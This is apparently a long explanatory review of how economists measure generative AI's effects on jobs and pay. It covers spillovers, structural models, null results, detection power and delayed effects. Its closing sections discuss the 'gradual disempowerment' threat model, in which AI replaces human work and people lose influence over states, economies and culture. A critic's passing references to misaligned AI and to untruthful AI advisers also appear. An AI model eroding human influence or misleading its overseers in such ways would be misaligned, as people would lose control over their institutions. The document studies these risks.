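change in pay = −(1/ε) × (A × p − E × n) − [(ε − η) / (εη)] × g

Here p is the effect of chatbot use on users' pay, and A is the share of workers who use chatbots at workplaces that don't encourage their use. n is the effect of encouragement on a workplace's employment, and E is the share of workplaces that encourage use. g is the average productivity gain across the sector, which the model derives from pay. The elasticity ε (epsilon) measures how readily customers switch between firms, and η (eta) measures how much more they buy when prices fall across the whole sector. If p, n and g are all zero, the change in pay is also zero.

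The estimates are close to zero but not exact, so they leave room for some spillover onto non-users. Suppose that chatbots raised users' pay by 2% and that encouragement lowered employment by 2%, the largest effects the study could not rule out. With illustrative values of ε = 4 and η = 1, and the Danish survey's figures for the shares of workers who used chatbots with and without encouragement, the formula gives a fall of about 1.3% in non-users' pay. With η = 0.5, the fall is about 2.4%. These are worst cases, but they show that even when a study precisely estimates a near-zero effect on adopters, the effect on everybody else can be less certain.

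The first premise fails if employers change their hiring in anticipation of AI. Suppose every Danish employer in the exposed occupations hired 10% fewer beginners because it expected AI to do their work, whether or not it had adopted a chatbot. Workplaces that encourage chatbots would show the same fall in hiring as the others, so n would be zero and the formula would imply no spillovers. Humlum and Vestergaard name "anticipatory hiring freezes" as a possible reason why young people's employment fell in Denmark, and their argument can't rule this out.

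Comparing workplaces that encourage chatbots with those that don't also misses economy-wide shocks that affect both groups equally. For example, an American software company might use AI to undercut all its Danish competitors, or investment in data centres might raise interest rates for every employer. Under the third premise, total employment is fixed, so the model can put a limit on the effect on pay but can't detect a net loss of jobs.

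The second premise is doubtful too. Chatbot users in the survey reported saving about 3% of their working hours on average, yet their pay didn't change. They may have overestimated the savings, or accepted easier work instead of more money, as Humlum and Vestergaard suggest. But if productivity rose and pay didn't, the model would show no productivity gain even though there was one.

Two of their other checks don't depend on the model. In one, the 11 exposed occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark, which is evidence against a large loss of work confined to those occupations. But this check is a poor test for a freeze on hiring beginners, because young people hold only about 8% of the jobs in these occupations. If a tenth of the young people's jobs disappeared, the occupations' share of employment would fall only from 20% to about 19.9%.

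They also asked people directly, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. A worker would probably notice losing a contract to a colleague who uses a chatbot, but she could hardly know that her last raise would have been one percent larger without chatbots. The survey didn't include people who had never been hired in these occupations.

The Danish evidence is therefore fairly convincing that, through 2024, workplaces with chatbots were not taking many workers or customers from those without.

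### Using a model to recover the total

Another approach is to build a model of the whole economy that reproduces the relative estimate, and use it to calculate the total. The best-known precedent is Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2020 study of industrial robots. They compared American commuting zones, groups of counties where people live and work, by how many robots per thousand workers their industries had adopted between 1990 and 2007. Employment and pay in the zones with more robots fell relative to the other zones. But the zones trade with each other, so a factory that installs robots can take business away from factories elsewhere, while its customers across the country benefit from lower prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore built a model of trading regions to estimate the effect of robots on the whole country.

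Huang adapted this method to the earlier forms of AI that American firms used before 2022. The regional comparison can be written as

change in employment in a zone = a + b × the zone's AI exposure

The regression estimates b, which is negative. Any effect of AI that reaches all zones equally, such as higher national income, is part of the constant a, along with every other nationwide change. Huang chose the model's parameters so that the model matched the estimated b exactly, then used the model to calculate AI's contribution to a.

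In the model, a firm pays a fixed cost to adopt AI, which can then do some tasks more cheaply than workers can. If AI saves little money, it replaces workers without lowering prices much, and total employment falls. If it saves more, cheaper products and higher incomes create enough demand for other work to more than offset the lost jobs. When AI is 27% cheaper than human labour at the tasks it takes over, one more adopting firm per thousand raises the share of Americans in work by 0.14 percentage points, even though zones with more AI still do worse than the rest. Huang considers savings of up to 30% realistic, and over that range the effect runs from −0.20 to +0.15 points.

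The possible reversal of sign is more informative than the figures, because the model also implies implausibly large effects on output. In the model, adoption by one firm in a thousand raises national output by 2.3 to 5.5%. At that rate, adoption by 18% of firms, the Census Bureau's figure for February 2026, would have multiplied American output several times over.

For generative AI, Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, show particularly clearly which assumptions decide the outcome. Each occupation in their model combines workers with machines, and workers can change occupation. Three elasticities matter. The substitution elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily machines replace workers within an occupation. The demand elasticity ψ (psi) measures how much more of the occupation's output people buy when it gets cheaper. The reallocation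 elasticity κ (kappa) measures how easily workers move elsewhere. In the simplest version of the model,

change in relative pay = (σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1) × change in relative cost

Suppose that AI lowers the cost of bookkeeping by 10% relative to nursing. The elasticities below are invented.

| σ | ψ | κ | Bookkeepers' pay relative to nurses' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −5% |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | −1.7% |
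| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | +6% |

In the first row, machines replace bookkeepers easily and demand for bookkeeping grows little, so bookkeepers' pay falls relative to nurses'. In the last row, clients buy so much more bookkeeping that pay rises. The middle row differs from the first only in that bookkeepers can change occupations more easily. As they move into nursing, they hold down pay there, and the gap almost closes. A researcher comparing pay in the two occupations would find little effect of AI, although many people had changed jobs and nurses were earning less than they otherwise would.

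Carpena and Galle estimate that large language models raise total real income by 8.7%. About a fifth of the gain comes from longer hours and about 30% from a higher employment rate. Pay rises in every occupation, but least for scientific technicians and administrative workers. These figures are predictions based on assumptions about AI, not measurements of its effects since 2022. Because the technology was too new to estimate elasticities from its own effects, Carpena and Galle estimated the reallocation elasticities from earlier shifts between occupations and took the demand and substitution elasticities from outside sources.

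A second recent model shows how much such totals can depend on the costs of adopting AI. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) model AI as simplifying tasks as well as automating them, so that less skilled workers can compete for jobs that used to be out of reach. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28% if everyone adopts AI, but by only 0.3% when they include adoption costs, which they estimate from current patterns of use. The predicted fall in inequality depends much less on these costs. The ratio of wages near the top to wages near the bottom falls by 24% without them and by 15% with them.

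A good match to the relative estimates is therefore weak evidence that a model's total is correct, because many combinations of assumptions can produce the same gap between exposed and less exposed workers but different outcomes for each group. Researchers using such models should report the total under each plausible combination, as Huang does, and check the model's other predictions against national statistics.

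### Comparing larger units

Researchers can also capture more of the spillovers by comparing larger units. If a bookkeeper loses her job and finds another across town, the loss shows up in a comparison of firms but not in a comparison of cities. Estimates at several levels can also show where displaced workers went. For example, if exposed firms lose 10% of their jobs relative to other firms, while equally exposed cities lose only 4% relative to other cities, other employers in the same city probably absorbed much of the difference. But larger units are fewer, with only one at the national level, and they differ in more ways, so confounding is harder to rule out.

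Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, attempt an estimate for the United States as a whole. The two Federal Reserve economists study the *natural rate* of unemployment, the rate that remains once booms and slumps are set aside. They divide workers by AI exposure and adoption and estimate the long-run trends in how often each group loses and finds jobs. A standard formula converts these into an unemployment rate:

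unemployment rate = job-loss rate / (job-loss rate + job-finding rate)

If 2% of workers lose their jobs each month and 40% of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at 2 / 42 = 4.8%. If only 38% find one, it settles at 2 / 40 = 5.0%, even though workers lose their jobs at the same rate. Ahn and Carollo find that the natural rate of unemployment has risen by about this much, roughly 0.2 percentage points, since large language models arrived, mainly because people in jobs with high AI exposure and adoption find new work more slowly. A separate theoretical calculation gives a rise of 0.1 to 0.15 points.

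This approach handles moves between occupations well, since a bookkeeper who becomes a nurse is no longer unemployed. But it misses people who give up looking for work, because official statistics don't count them as unemployed. The rise is also hard to attribute to AI. The method separates lasting changes from temporary ones, but remote work or a lasting fall in demand for graduates could have slowed hiring in the same jobs over the same years. Ahn and Carollo say the estimate is subject to considerable uncertainty, and see recent signs of recovery in hiring among the most affected workers.

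### When everyone uses AI

The missing intercept becomes more important as AI spreads. Meng and Chen consider a case in which each occupation's AI use is an amount shared by all occupations plus an amount that rises with exposure. The shared amount cancels out of any comparison between occupations. In the invented example below, each percentage point of working hours done with AI removes 0.5% of jobs, and the two groups of occupations are the same size.

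| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hours done with AI, exposed occupations | 10% | 30% |
| Hours done with AI, less exposed occupations | 2% | 26% |
| Jobs lost, exposed occupations | 5% | 15% |
| Jobs lost, less exposed occupations | 1% | 13% |
| Difference-in-differences estimate | −4 points | −2 points |
| Total effect on employment | −3% | −14% |

The estimate halves while the total loss more than quadruples. A researcher who watched only the comparison would conclude that AI's effect was fading.

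Good data on AI use can partly solve this problem. Dividing the estimate by the gap in use gives −4 / 8 = −0.5 early on and −2 / 4 = −0.5 later, which is the correct effect per point of use both times. Multiplying that effect by average use, 6% and then 28%, gives the correct totals. But this method works only if the effect is proportional to use and there are no spillovers, and it can magnify chance errors. If the standard error of each comparison is 2 points, the standard error of the total is 6 × 2 / 8 = 1.5 points early on and 28 × 2 / 4 = 14 points later. The later estimate, a loss of 14%, would then be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

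Once all occupations use AI equally, the gap in use is zero and the calculation is impossible. Countries that adopted AI more slowly could serve as a comparison group for a while, but AI could affect them too, because they buy from and compete with the firms that use it. Once those countries caught up, researchers would have to compare each country with its own past and attribute to AI any change they couldn't otherwise explain.

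## Judging what a null result rules out

Many American studies have compared workers who are more exposed to AI with those who are less exposed, and found no clear difference in employment or unemployment since 2022. Economists call this a *null result*, an estimate that chance alone could explain. It may mean that AI has had no effect, or that the study was too imprecise to detect one. Judging which is more likely requires estimating how large an effect the study could have detected and how large an effect AI could plausibly have had by then.

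### American studies without a clear effect

Most of these studies use the Current Population Survey. It samples too few young software developers to track them, but it is large enough to compare big groups of occupations.

*AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025), a report for a Washington think tank, divided occupations into fifths using the exposure index of Felten and colleagues. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. Exposed workers were no more likely than before to leave the labour force or move to less exposed occupations. But on two of the five exposure scores the researchers tried, unemployment rose more among exposed workers, by about 0.2 and 0.3 points.

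The advantage of exposed workers has since almost disappeared. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from Stanford economists, reran the analysis with data into 2026. By then, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and 0.85 in the least exposed, so the difference had shrunk from 0.64 points to 0.08. That is still a null result, but exposed workers did worse than the others over the latest year or so. Without a confidence interval, it is hard to say whether this shift is more than noise.

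Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with the 30% who have none. The gap in unemployment between them has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that they could have detected a relative rise of about one percentage point. A "Great Recession for white-collar workers", their term for unemployment in the exposed group doubling from 3% to 6%, would therefore be easily detectable. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory still found no relative rise in July 2026, although hiring of young people into exposed jobs had softened.

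The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the mix of occupations. Its researchers wrote in a Brookings article that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations at greatest risk. They found a broadly stable labour market over the first 33 months. According to the Brookings review, the mix has been changing about as fast as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

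The occupational mix is a blunt measure, however, because it doesn't change when employers hire older people instead of young ones for the same occupation. The units can also make a change look smaller than it is. Meng and Chen give the lab's published interval for the average exposed occupation as about 0.008 percentage points of national employment in either direction. An occupation with 0.2% of all jobs would have to lose 4% of its workers for its share to fall by that much.

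Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the ADP payroll study, had earlier found little sign of an overall effect in the household survey. In *AI and Labor Markets*, Chandar (2025) explains that the payroll records changed his mind about young workers, for whom the survey evidence had been weak at best. He still considered the effect on total employment small.

Meng and Chen re-estimated three of these comparisons with the household survey and calculated an interval for each. The employment figures are in log points.

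| Design | Period | Change for exposed workers relative to others | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, Yale Budget Lab | Early 2022 to early 2026 | +1.3 | −5.0 to +7.6 |
| Employment, Chandar | Late 2022 to early 2025 | +0.6 | −4.9 to +6.3 |
| Unemployment rate, Massenkoff and McCrory | November 2022 to January 2026 | +0.21 percentage points | −0.15 to +0.58 |

The employment intervals are consistent with the payroll study, which found a gap of 21 percentage points for workers aged 22 to 25. If that age group holds its usual 7.4% of jobs in exposed occupations, the gap amounts to 0.21 × 7.4% ≈ 1.6% of employment in those occupations, far too small for these comparisons to detect.

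### The minimum detectable effect

An estimate usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Estimates scatter around it, so about half of them fall short, and the study misses the effect half the time. To find it 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero. The *minimum detectable effect* is therefore

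minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The 80% is the study's *power*, its chance of detecting an effect of that size. In the invented country, AI removed 10,000 jobs from exposed occupations. If the standard error is 3,000 jobs, the minimum detectable effect is 8,400, so the study would probably detect the loss. If the standard error is 6,000, the minimum detectable effect is 16,800, and the study would miss the loss about 62% of the time.

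Researchers should calculate the minimum detectable effect before they collect data, to decide whether a study is worth running. Once they have an estimate, its confidence interval better shows which effects they can rule out. The unemployment interval in the table above implies a standard error of about 0.19 points and a minimum detectable effect of about half a point. Massenkoff and McCrory's rough figure was one point, so the data now allow a more precise estimate than that figure implied.

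An estimate is not statistically significant when it is small relative to its standard error, so the true effect may still be large. Hartley and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, workers' monthly risk of becoming unemployed rose by 0.14 percentage points more in occupations where they predicted AI adoption to be ten percentage points higher. The standard error was 0.12, so the result isn't significant. But the 95% confidence interval extends to a rise of 0.37 points, and only about 1.1% of workers become unemployed in a typical month, so the data are compatible with a risk one-third higher than usual.

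Hartley and colleagues emphasize that their intervals exclude anything close to the mass displacement that dominates public discussion. The average worker in their survey estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. But few people would call a one-third increase in job loss small. The result for job advertisements also depends on the exposure score. With the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, ten points more predicted adoption was associated with a 2.7% fall in advertisements, which was not statistically significant. With Anthropic's score, the fall was 11% and statistically significant. The researchers distrust the second result because firms under pressure to cut costs may use AI more.

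The choice of outcome also affects what a null can rule out, and unemployment is a particularly insensitive one. Suppose AI removes 1,000 jobs every month, a quarter of the people affected start looking for work, and 45% of those looking stop each month because they find a job or give up. The number of extra unemployed people then levels off at

250 / 0.45 ≈ 556

After three years, AI has removed 36,000 jobs, but the survey would count only about 556 extra unemployed people. Because Meng and Chen use similar rates to convert the unemployment result into job losses, they treat that result as weaker evidence than the employment comparisons.

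### If every saved hour became a lost job

A null result is reassuring only if it rules out effects that AI could plausibly have had. Meng and Chen tested whether the American null results do this by comparing them with a deliberately extreme benchmark. Workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2% of their hours, and the benchmark assumes that employers turn all of that saved time into lower employment.

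Their first test uses the federal government's survey of employers, which provides employment figures for 686 occupations. They related each occupation's employment growth from May 2022 to May 2025 to its observed exposure, comparing occupations within the same broad group and adjusting for pay. One standard deviation more exposure went with a change of −0.0069 in the logarithm of employment, or about −0.7%. With a standard error of 0.0076, this is a null result. The lower end of its confidence interval gives the largest loss that the data allow:

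largest loss per standard deviation = 0.0069 + 1.96 × 0.0076 = 0.0218

A standard deviation of exposure is 0.180 on a scale from zero to one, so

largest loss per full point of exposure = 0.0218 / 0.180 = 0.121

The benchmark has to be in the same units. If time savings are proportional to exposure, the benchmark loss per full point is the average saving divided by the average exposure. The official figures for May 2025 combine six surveys spread over three years, and almost nobody used generative AI at the time of the first one. The published numbers imply an average saving of about 1% of hours over that period, and an average exposure of about 0.13:

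benchmark loss per full point of exposure ≈ 0.01 / 0.13 ≈ 0.077

Meng and Chen give a range of 0.068 to 0.079, depending on how much AI use they assume for the spring of 2023. The data are consistent with losses of up to 0.121, about one and a half times the top of that range, so the data don't rule out that every saved hour became a lost job.

The estimate corresponds to a loss of 0.0069 / 0.180 = 0.038 per point of exposure, which is about halfway between zero and the benchmark, so it doesn't favour "no effect" either. The benchmark effect is between 0.012 and 0.014 per standard deviation, or 1.6 to 1.9 standard errors, so the test had only about a 36 to 46% chance of detecting it. A null result was therefore the most likely outcome even if employers had converted all the saved time into job cuts.

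With the estimate unchanged, the standard error would have to shrink by 51 to 64% to rule out full conversion of time savings into job cuts. Growing AI use would also help, because it makes the benchmark effect larger. With the same standard error, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.0076 / 0.180 = 0.118 per point of exposure. Under full conversion, workers would have to save an average of about 1.6% of their hours over the period of the surveys to produce an effect that large. If employers turned only half of the savings into job cuts, workers would have to save about 3.1%.

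The null also depends on comparing occupations within broad groups, such as accountants with other business occupations. Without that adjustment, the coefficient is −0.027 (interval −0.041 to −0.013), a significant decline and larger than full conversion would cause. But the same regression gives −0.016 for 2016 to 2019, so at least part of the decline probably reflects an older trend.

The actual effect could be smaller than full conversion implies, because employers can use saved time to serve more customers, or larger, because the reported savings leave out jobs that AI has taken over entirely.

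### The household survey and the hours behind it

Meng and Chen's second test uses the employment comparisons from the household survey to calculate *q*, the proportional fall in employment divided by the share of working time spent using AI. If *q* is 0.5, an occupation whose workers spend 10% of their time using AI loses about 5% of its jobs. Workers report saving roughly 0.35 hours for each hour they spend using AI, so *q* would be about 0.35 if all the saved time were converted into job cuts.

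The version based on Chandar's design shows how the calculation works. The more and less exposed groups differ by 0.31 in observed exposure, and Meng and Chen estimate that each full point of exposure means 36% more working time with AI. The largest relative fall in employment the data allow is 4.9%:

largest q ≈ 0.049 / (0.31 × 0.36) = 0.44

Their exact calculation, which adds up the responses of individual occupations, gives 0.45. Full conversion in the same period would be 0.35, so this null result can't exclude it. The Yale Budget Lab's design comes closer, with a largest q of 0.39 against a full-conversion benchmark of 0.36. Removing earlier trends lowers this limit to between 0.37 and 0.39, still above the benchmark. One of these versions excluded full conversion in an earlier run with only 499 simulated samples, but not when rerun with nearly two million.

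Besides parallel trends, the calculation requires that an hour of AI use has the same effect on employment in every occupation, that workers in the time-use survey resemble those in the employment data, and that there are no spillovers related to exposure. Meng and Chen also acknowledge that they chose which occupations to include after they knew the results.

The most important assumption is that AI use is proportional to exposure, so that an occupation with twice the exposure spends twice the share of its hours using AI. If use rises more steeply than that, the difference in use between the groups is larger, and a similar path of employment in both is stronger evidence against job losses. With a slope 20% steeper, the largest q in the Budget Lab comparison falls to 0.39 / 1.2 = 0.33, below the benchmark of 0.36, so the data exclude full conversion. To exclude it, the slope must be more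 than 10% steeper than proportional in the Budget Lab comparison and more than 31% steeper in Chandar's.

Such a slope is hard to reconcile with the national figures. Suppose workers spend 5% of their hours using AI on average, and the slope is 20% steeper than proportional. Occupations with no observed exposure would then spend 5 × (1 − 1.2) = −1% of their hours using AI, which is impossible. The exclusion could hold only if the national average doesn't apply to the occupations in the comparison.

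The available data suggest that the proportional assumption makes the null results look more informative than they are. Across 22 broad occupational groups, the estimated slope is only 0.23 of the proportional one, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.56. With that slope, the largest q would be 0.39 / 0.23 = 1.7, nearly five times full conversion. This figure is only illustrative, because averages for broad groups may not reflect the occupations within them. Better records of AI use by occupation would therefore be as valuable as a larger employment survey.

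If parallel trends hold, the null results still rule out a loss of more than about 5% of jobs in exposed occupations, relative to others, by early 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. Nothing on that scale had happened to the workforce as a whole. But the results can't distinguish between employers that cut no jobs in response to AI and employers that cut one job for every job's worth of time AI saved.

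### Why an effect could arrive late

Even a precise null result may come too early to rule out a later effect, because employers can take years to respond to a new technology. The simplest reason is that many prefer to reduce staff by not replacing people who leave. Suppose an accounting firm has 100 employees, ten of whom leave each year, and AI lets it manage with 80. If the firm replaces only half of those who leave, it takes about four years to reach 80, and employment falls by only 5% in the first year.

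Ahn and Carollo find this kind of adjustment among workers with high AI exposure and adoption. These workers now find jobs more slowly and move directly from one employer to another less often, but their risk of losing a job has changed about as much as everyone else's. Massenkoff and McCrory found that people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though the result is barely significant. Their unemployment comparison could easily miss this because people looking for their first job have no previous occupation, so the survey can't classify them as exposed.

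Pay adjusts slowly too, usually through smaller raises. If AI made bookkeepers' work worth 6% less, and employers cut annual raises from 3% to 1% in response, pay would take three years to adjust. Ahn and Carollo report that pay used to grow faster in jobs with high AI exposure and adoption, and that this advantage has narrowed considerably since language models arrived. This could be the start of such an adjustment, but a weak market for office jobs would have the same effect.

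SIEPR's brief explains that measured productivity may fall at first when firms adopt a technology, because they divert people and money to reorganizing their work. Economists call this the *productivity J-curve* because a graph of productivity dips before it rises.

| | Before AI | While reorganizing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees handling claims | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Employees rebuilding procedures | 0 | 15 | 0 |
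| Total employees | 100 | 105 | 80 |
| Claims handled per day | 1,000 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Claims per employee | 10.0 | 8.6 | 13.8 |

A researcher who studied the company during the reorganization would conclude that AI had created jobs and made workers less productive. Both findings would be correct for that year, but both would reverse later. The final number of employees depends on demand, and could exceed 100 if lower prices brought in enough new customers.

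Personal computers followed a similar course. Firms invested heavily in them in the 1980s, but they needed new software, retraining and reorganization, and according to SIEPR the measurable returns didn't appear until the late 1990s. In an interview published by EconoFact (2026), the economist Michael Klein points out that electricity took decades to spread through manufacturing. He adds that firms may see little advantage in adopting AI first, since they can wait and learn from others' mistakes. These precedents make a long delay plausible for AI, but they don't show that the eventual effect will be job loss.

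### Telling a late effect from no effect

Researchers can explain away any null result by saying the effects will come later. To make that claim testable, they have to specify in advance what should change first, and by when.

If employers reduce staff by not replacing leavers, employment should fall first in jobs that people leave often. A call centre that loses 40 of its 100 agents a year could cut 20 positions in one year by replacing only half of those who leave, while the accounting firm would need four years. Since any hiring slump hits high-turnover jobs first, the right comparison is between exposed and less exposed occupations with similar turnover. If AI is having a delayed effect, an employment gap between the two should open early among high-turnover jobs and later among the rest. If AI has no effect, exposure should make no difference to employment at any level of turnover.

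To test whether a J-curve explains a null result, researchers could line firms up by the date they began reorganizing around AI, as adoption studies do with the date of first use. Spending on reorganization should rise first, then output per worker. Any change in staffing should follow, after a similar delay at early and late adopters. Suppose researchers expect the full effect within three years, and firms that began reorganizing three years ago have higher output per worker but the same staffing as comparable firms. If the confidence interval for the difference in staffing is narrow enough to exclude a meaningful loss, a lag is no longer a good explanation for the null result. An interval that includes both zero and a large loss would not rule that explanation out.

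The evidence so far, a fall in hiring without a rise in layoffs, is what we should expect early in a delayed effect, but it is also typical of a general hiring slump. Ahn and Carollo report signs that hiring is recovering among the most affected workers, which counts somewhat against a steadily building effect unless the recovery proves temporary.

### What a null from 2024 can say about 2026

A null result applies to the AI tools people had at the time and how much they used them. The Danish data end in December 2024, and Chandar's comparison ends in early 2025. American workers were then using generative AI for about 4 to 5% of their work hours, compared with about 6% in 2026. If each hour of use still has the same effect on employment, a 4% loss in exposed jobs that noise hid in late 2024 would have grown to about 6% by now.

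The effect of each hour of AI use may also have changed. A worker in 2024 typically asked a chatbot for help with part of a task, while much of Claude's work now consists of long autonomous sessions. An hour of AI use could now replace more labour, or let one employee supervise much more work. The older data can't show which, however precise they are. Brookings warns that even robust findings about current models could quickly become obsolete.

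Fairlie and Wu argue that 2026 may be the first year in which enough people used AI at work for its effects on new graduates to be detectable. They focused on June to August, when graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, which raised the unemployment rate by almost two more points. Neither measure showed a significant increase over previous summers. This null result is more relevant to current AI than the earlier ones, but it comes from a single summer, and the household survey includes few recent graduates. The 2024 results are evidence about 2026 only if the amount of AI use and the effect of each hour of use have stayed the same, and AI use has since increased.

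## Measuring human influence rather than jobs

Employment and pay are only indirect evidence of how much say people have in how their society is run. Retired people can decide an election without having jobs, and a dictatorship can have full employment while its people have little political say. To detect gradual disempowerment, researchers have to define human influence, find data that track it, and estimate how much of any change is due to AI.

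### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly provide what people want, and they ask why. Their argument has six steps:

1. Large social systems broadly serve human preferences, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
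3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful to people, AI will pursue that reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the rest.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable to secure their own survival.

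Most of the argument depends on the unintended influence in the second step. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing recruits. Even a dictator has to worry that the police might refuse an order. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages, and used AI for surveillance and policing, would risk less by ignoring its citizens. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft and interpret laws that few people understood.

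The reasoning for the other systems is similar. Firms produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they work. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas, a harmful ideology can survive without healthy human followers.

The fifth step addresses the objection that one system could correct another. Suppose wages collapse and the government pays everyone an income out of taxes on AI. People can still buy what they want, but they now rely on income from a state that no longer depends on them.

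Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Output and incomes could keep rising in the relative case, so the usual economic statistics would look healthy.

### Who would lose power

A detailed criticism appears in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website. The critic accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI systems can't own property, their owners receive what they earn. If they can, governments could tax their earnings heavily. Presidents and chief executives would keep their legal authority and would have AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose it, provided the advisers were truthful.

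On this view, the more likely danger is that power ends up with a very small group of people. The critic guesses that universal disempowerment in a world where AI systems reliably do what they should is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, addressed the point about ownership in an interview with Robert Wilbin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth. Suppose that landowners' wealth grows by 2% a year while the economy grows by 5%. After 50 years the landowners are 2.7 times as rich, but relative to the economy their wealth has shrunk to

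1.02⁵⁰ / 1.05⁵⁰ = 0.23

or less than a quarter of what it was. The example shows that owning today's assets may not be enough to keep power. But the aristocrats lost ground to factory owners, who were also human, so it fits the critic's prediction of concentrated power at least as well as it fits universal disempowerment.

The critic also objects to treating every decision handed to AI as a loss. Someone who hires a good lawyer gets more of what they want by letting the lawyer negotiate, and an AI system that acted faithfully for its user could do the same. Jan Kulveit answers in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that the most capable systems will probably come from a powerful company or government, so they may not represent the user. He also complains that critics keep shifting the problem to another part of society. When he points out that people could lose economic power,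 they reply that the state will redistribute income, and when he points out that the state could stop listening, they reply that democratic culture will prevent it.

That is a fair objection to relying on one system to correct another when both depend less on people, but it doesn't show that the correction would fail. Votes, laws and property rights might hold for a long time after the economic reasons for them had weakened, and the original paper doesn't estimate how long.

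The disagreement affects what researchers should measure. If a few owners and officials keep control, the total human share of income or authority stays high while most people's share collapses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), but acknowledges that this number does not show how influence is distributed. Choosing which kinds of influence to count is also partly a value judgement. A low score describes the present, but disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to recover.

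Human influence also lacks an obvious benchmark. An auditor can compare a company's actions with its board's decisions, but humanity, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out, has no board and no stated objectives. The paper defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset goals, which no existing statistic measures directly.

### Evidence from oil states

No government yet gets most of its revenue from taxing AI, but several have long relied on oil. Political scientists call these *rentier states*, and they offer the closest test of whether governments that don't need their citizens' money stop listening to them. Kulveit and colleagues mention them only as an illustration. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use the same comparison to argue for taxing AI use early, but they claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.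 This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are closer to examples of relative disempowerment because their citizens are well off by world standards but have few political rights.

A few examples can't show that oil is the cause. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil were less democratic, even after accounting for income. But many oil producers are in the Middle East, where authoritarian rule was common before anyone found oil.

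Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to solve this problem in 2011 by following countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century. Like difference-in-differences, this removes the effect of permanent differences between countries. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as their resource income grew, and in some of their estimates higher income was associated with more democracy.

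Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in 2014 and found that the effect depended on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. After governments took control of the industry, oil wealth did make a transition to democracy less likely. The proposed mechanism justifies splitting the data at that point, since oil can't free a government from relying on taxpayers until the government receives the money. Without such a reason, choosing a date that suits the theory would normally be suspicious.

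Local studies offer cleaner comparisons. In Brazil, towns just above fixed population thresholds get larger federal grants than nearly identical towns just below them. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues found that larger grants led to more corruption and weaker candidates for mayor. In Colombia, Luis Martínez found that extra local tax revenue improved public services more than extra oil royalties did.

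These studies make it plausible that officials are less accountable for money that residents didn't pay. They give much less reason to expect an established democracy to collapse, because the best national evidence concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. The comparison with oil may understate the danger from AI, because oil-rich rulers still need human police, soldiers and clerks. But it may overstate the danger if AI companies earn most of their money from domestic customers, because the government would still need those customers to prosper.

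### What the labour share measures

The first economic indicator on Kulveit and colleagues' list is the *labour share*, the fraction of national income paid to workers. It has the best data of any of their indicators, and in the United States it is at a record low.

labour share = workers' pay and benefits / value of output

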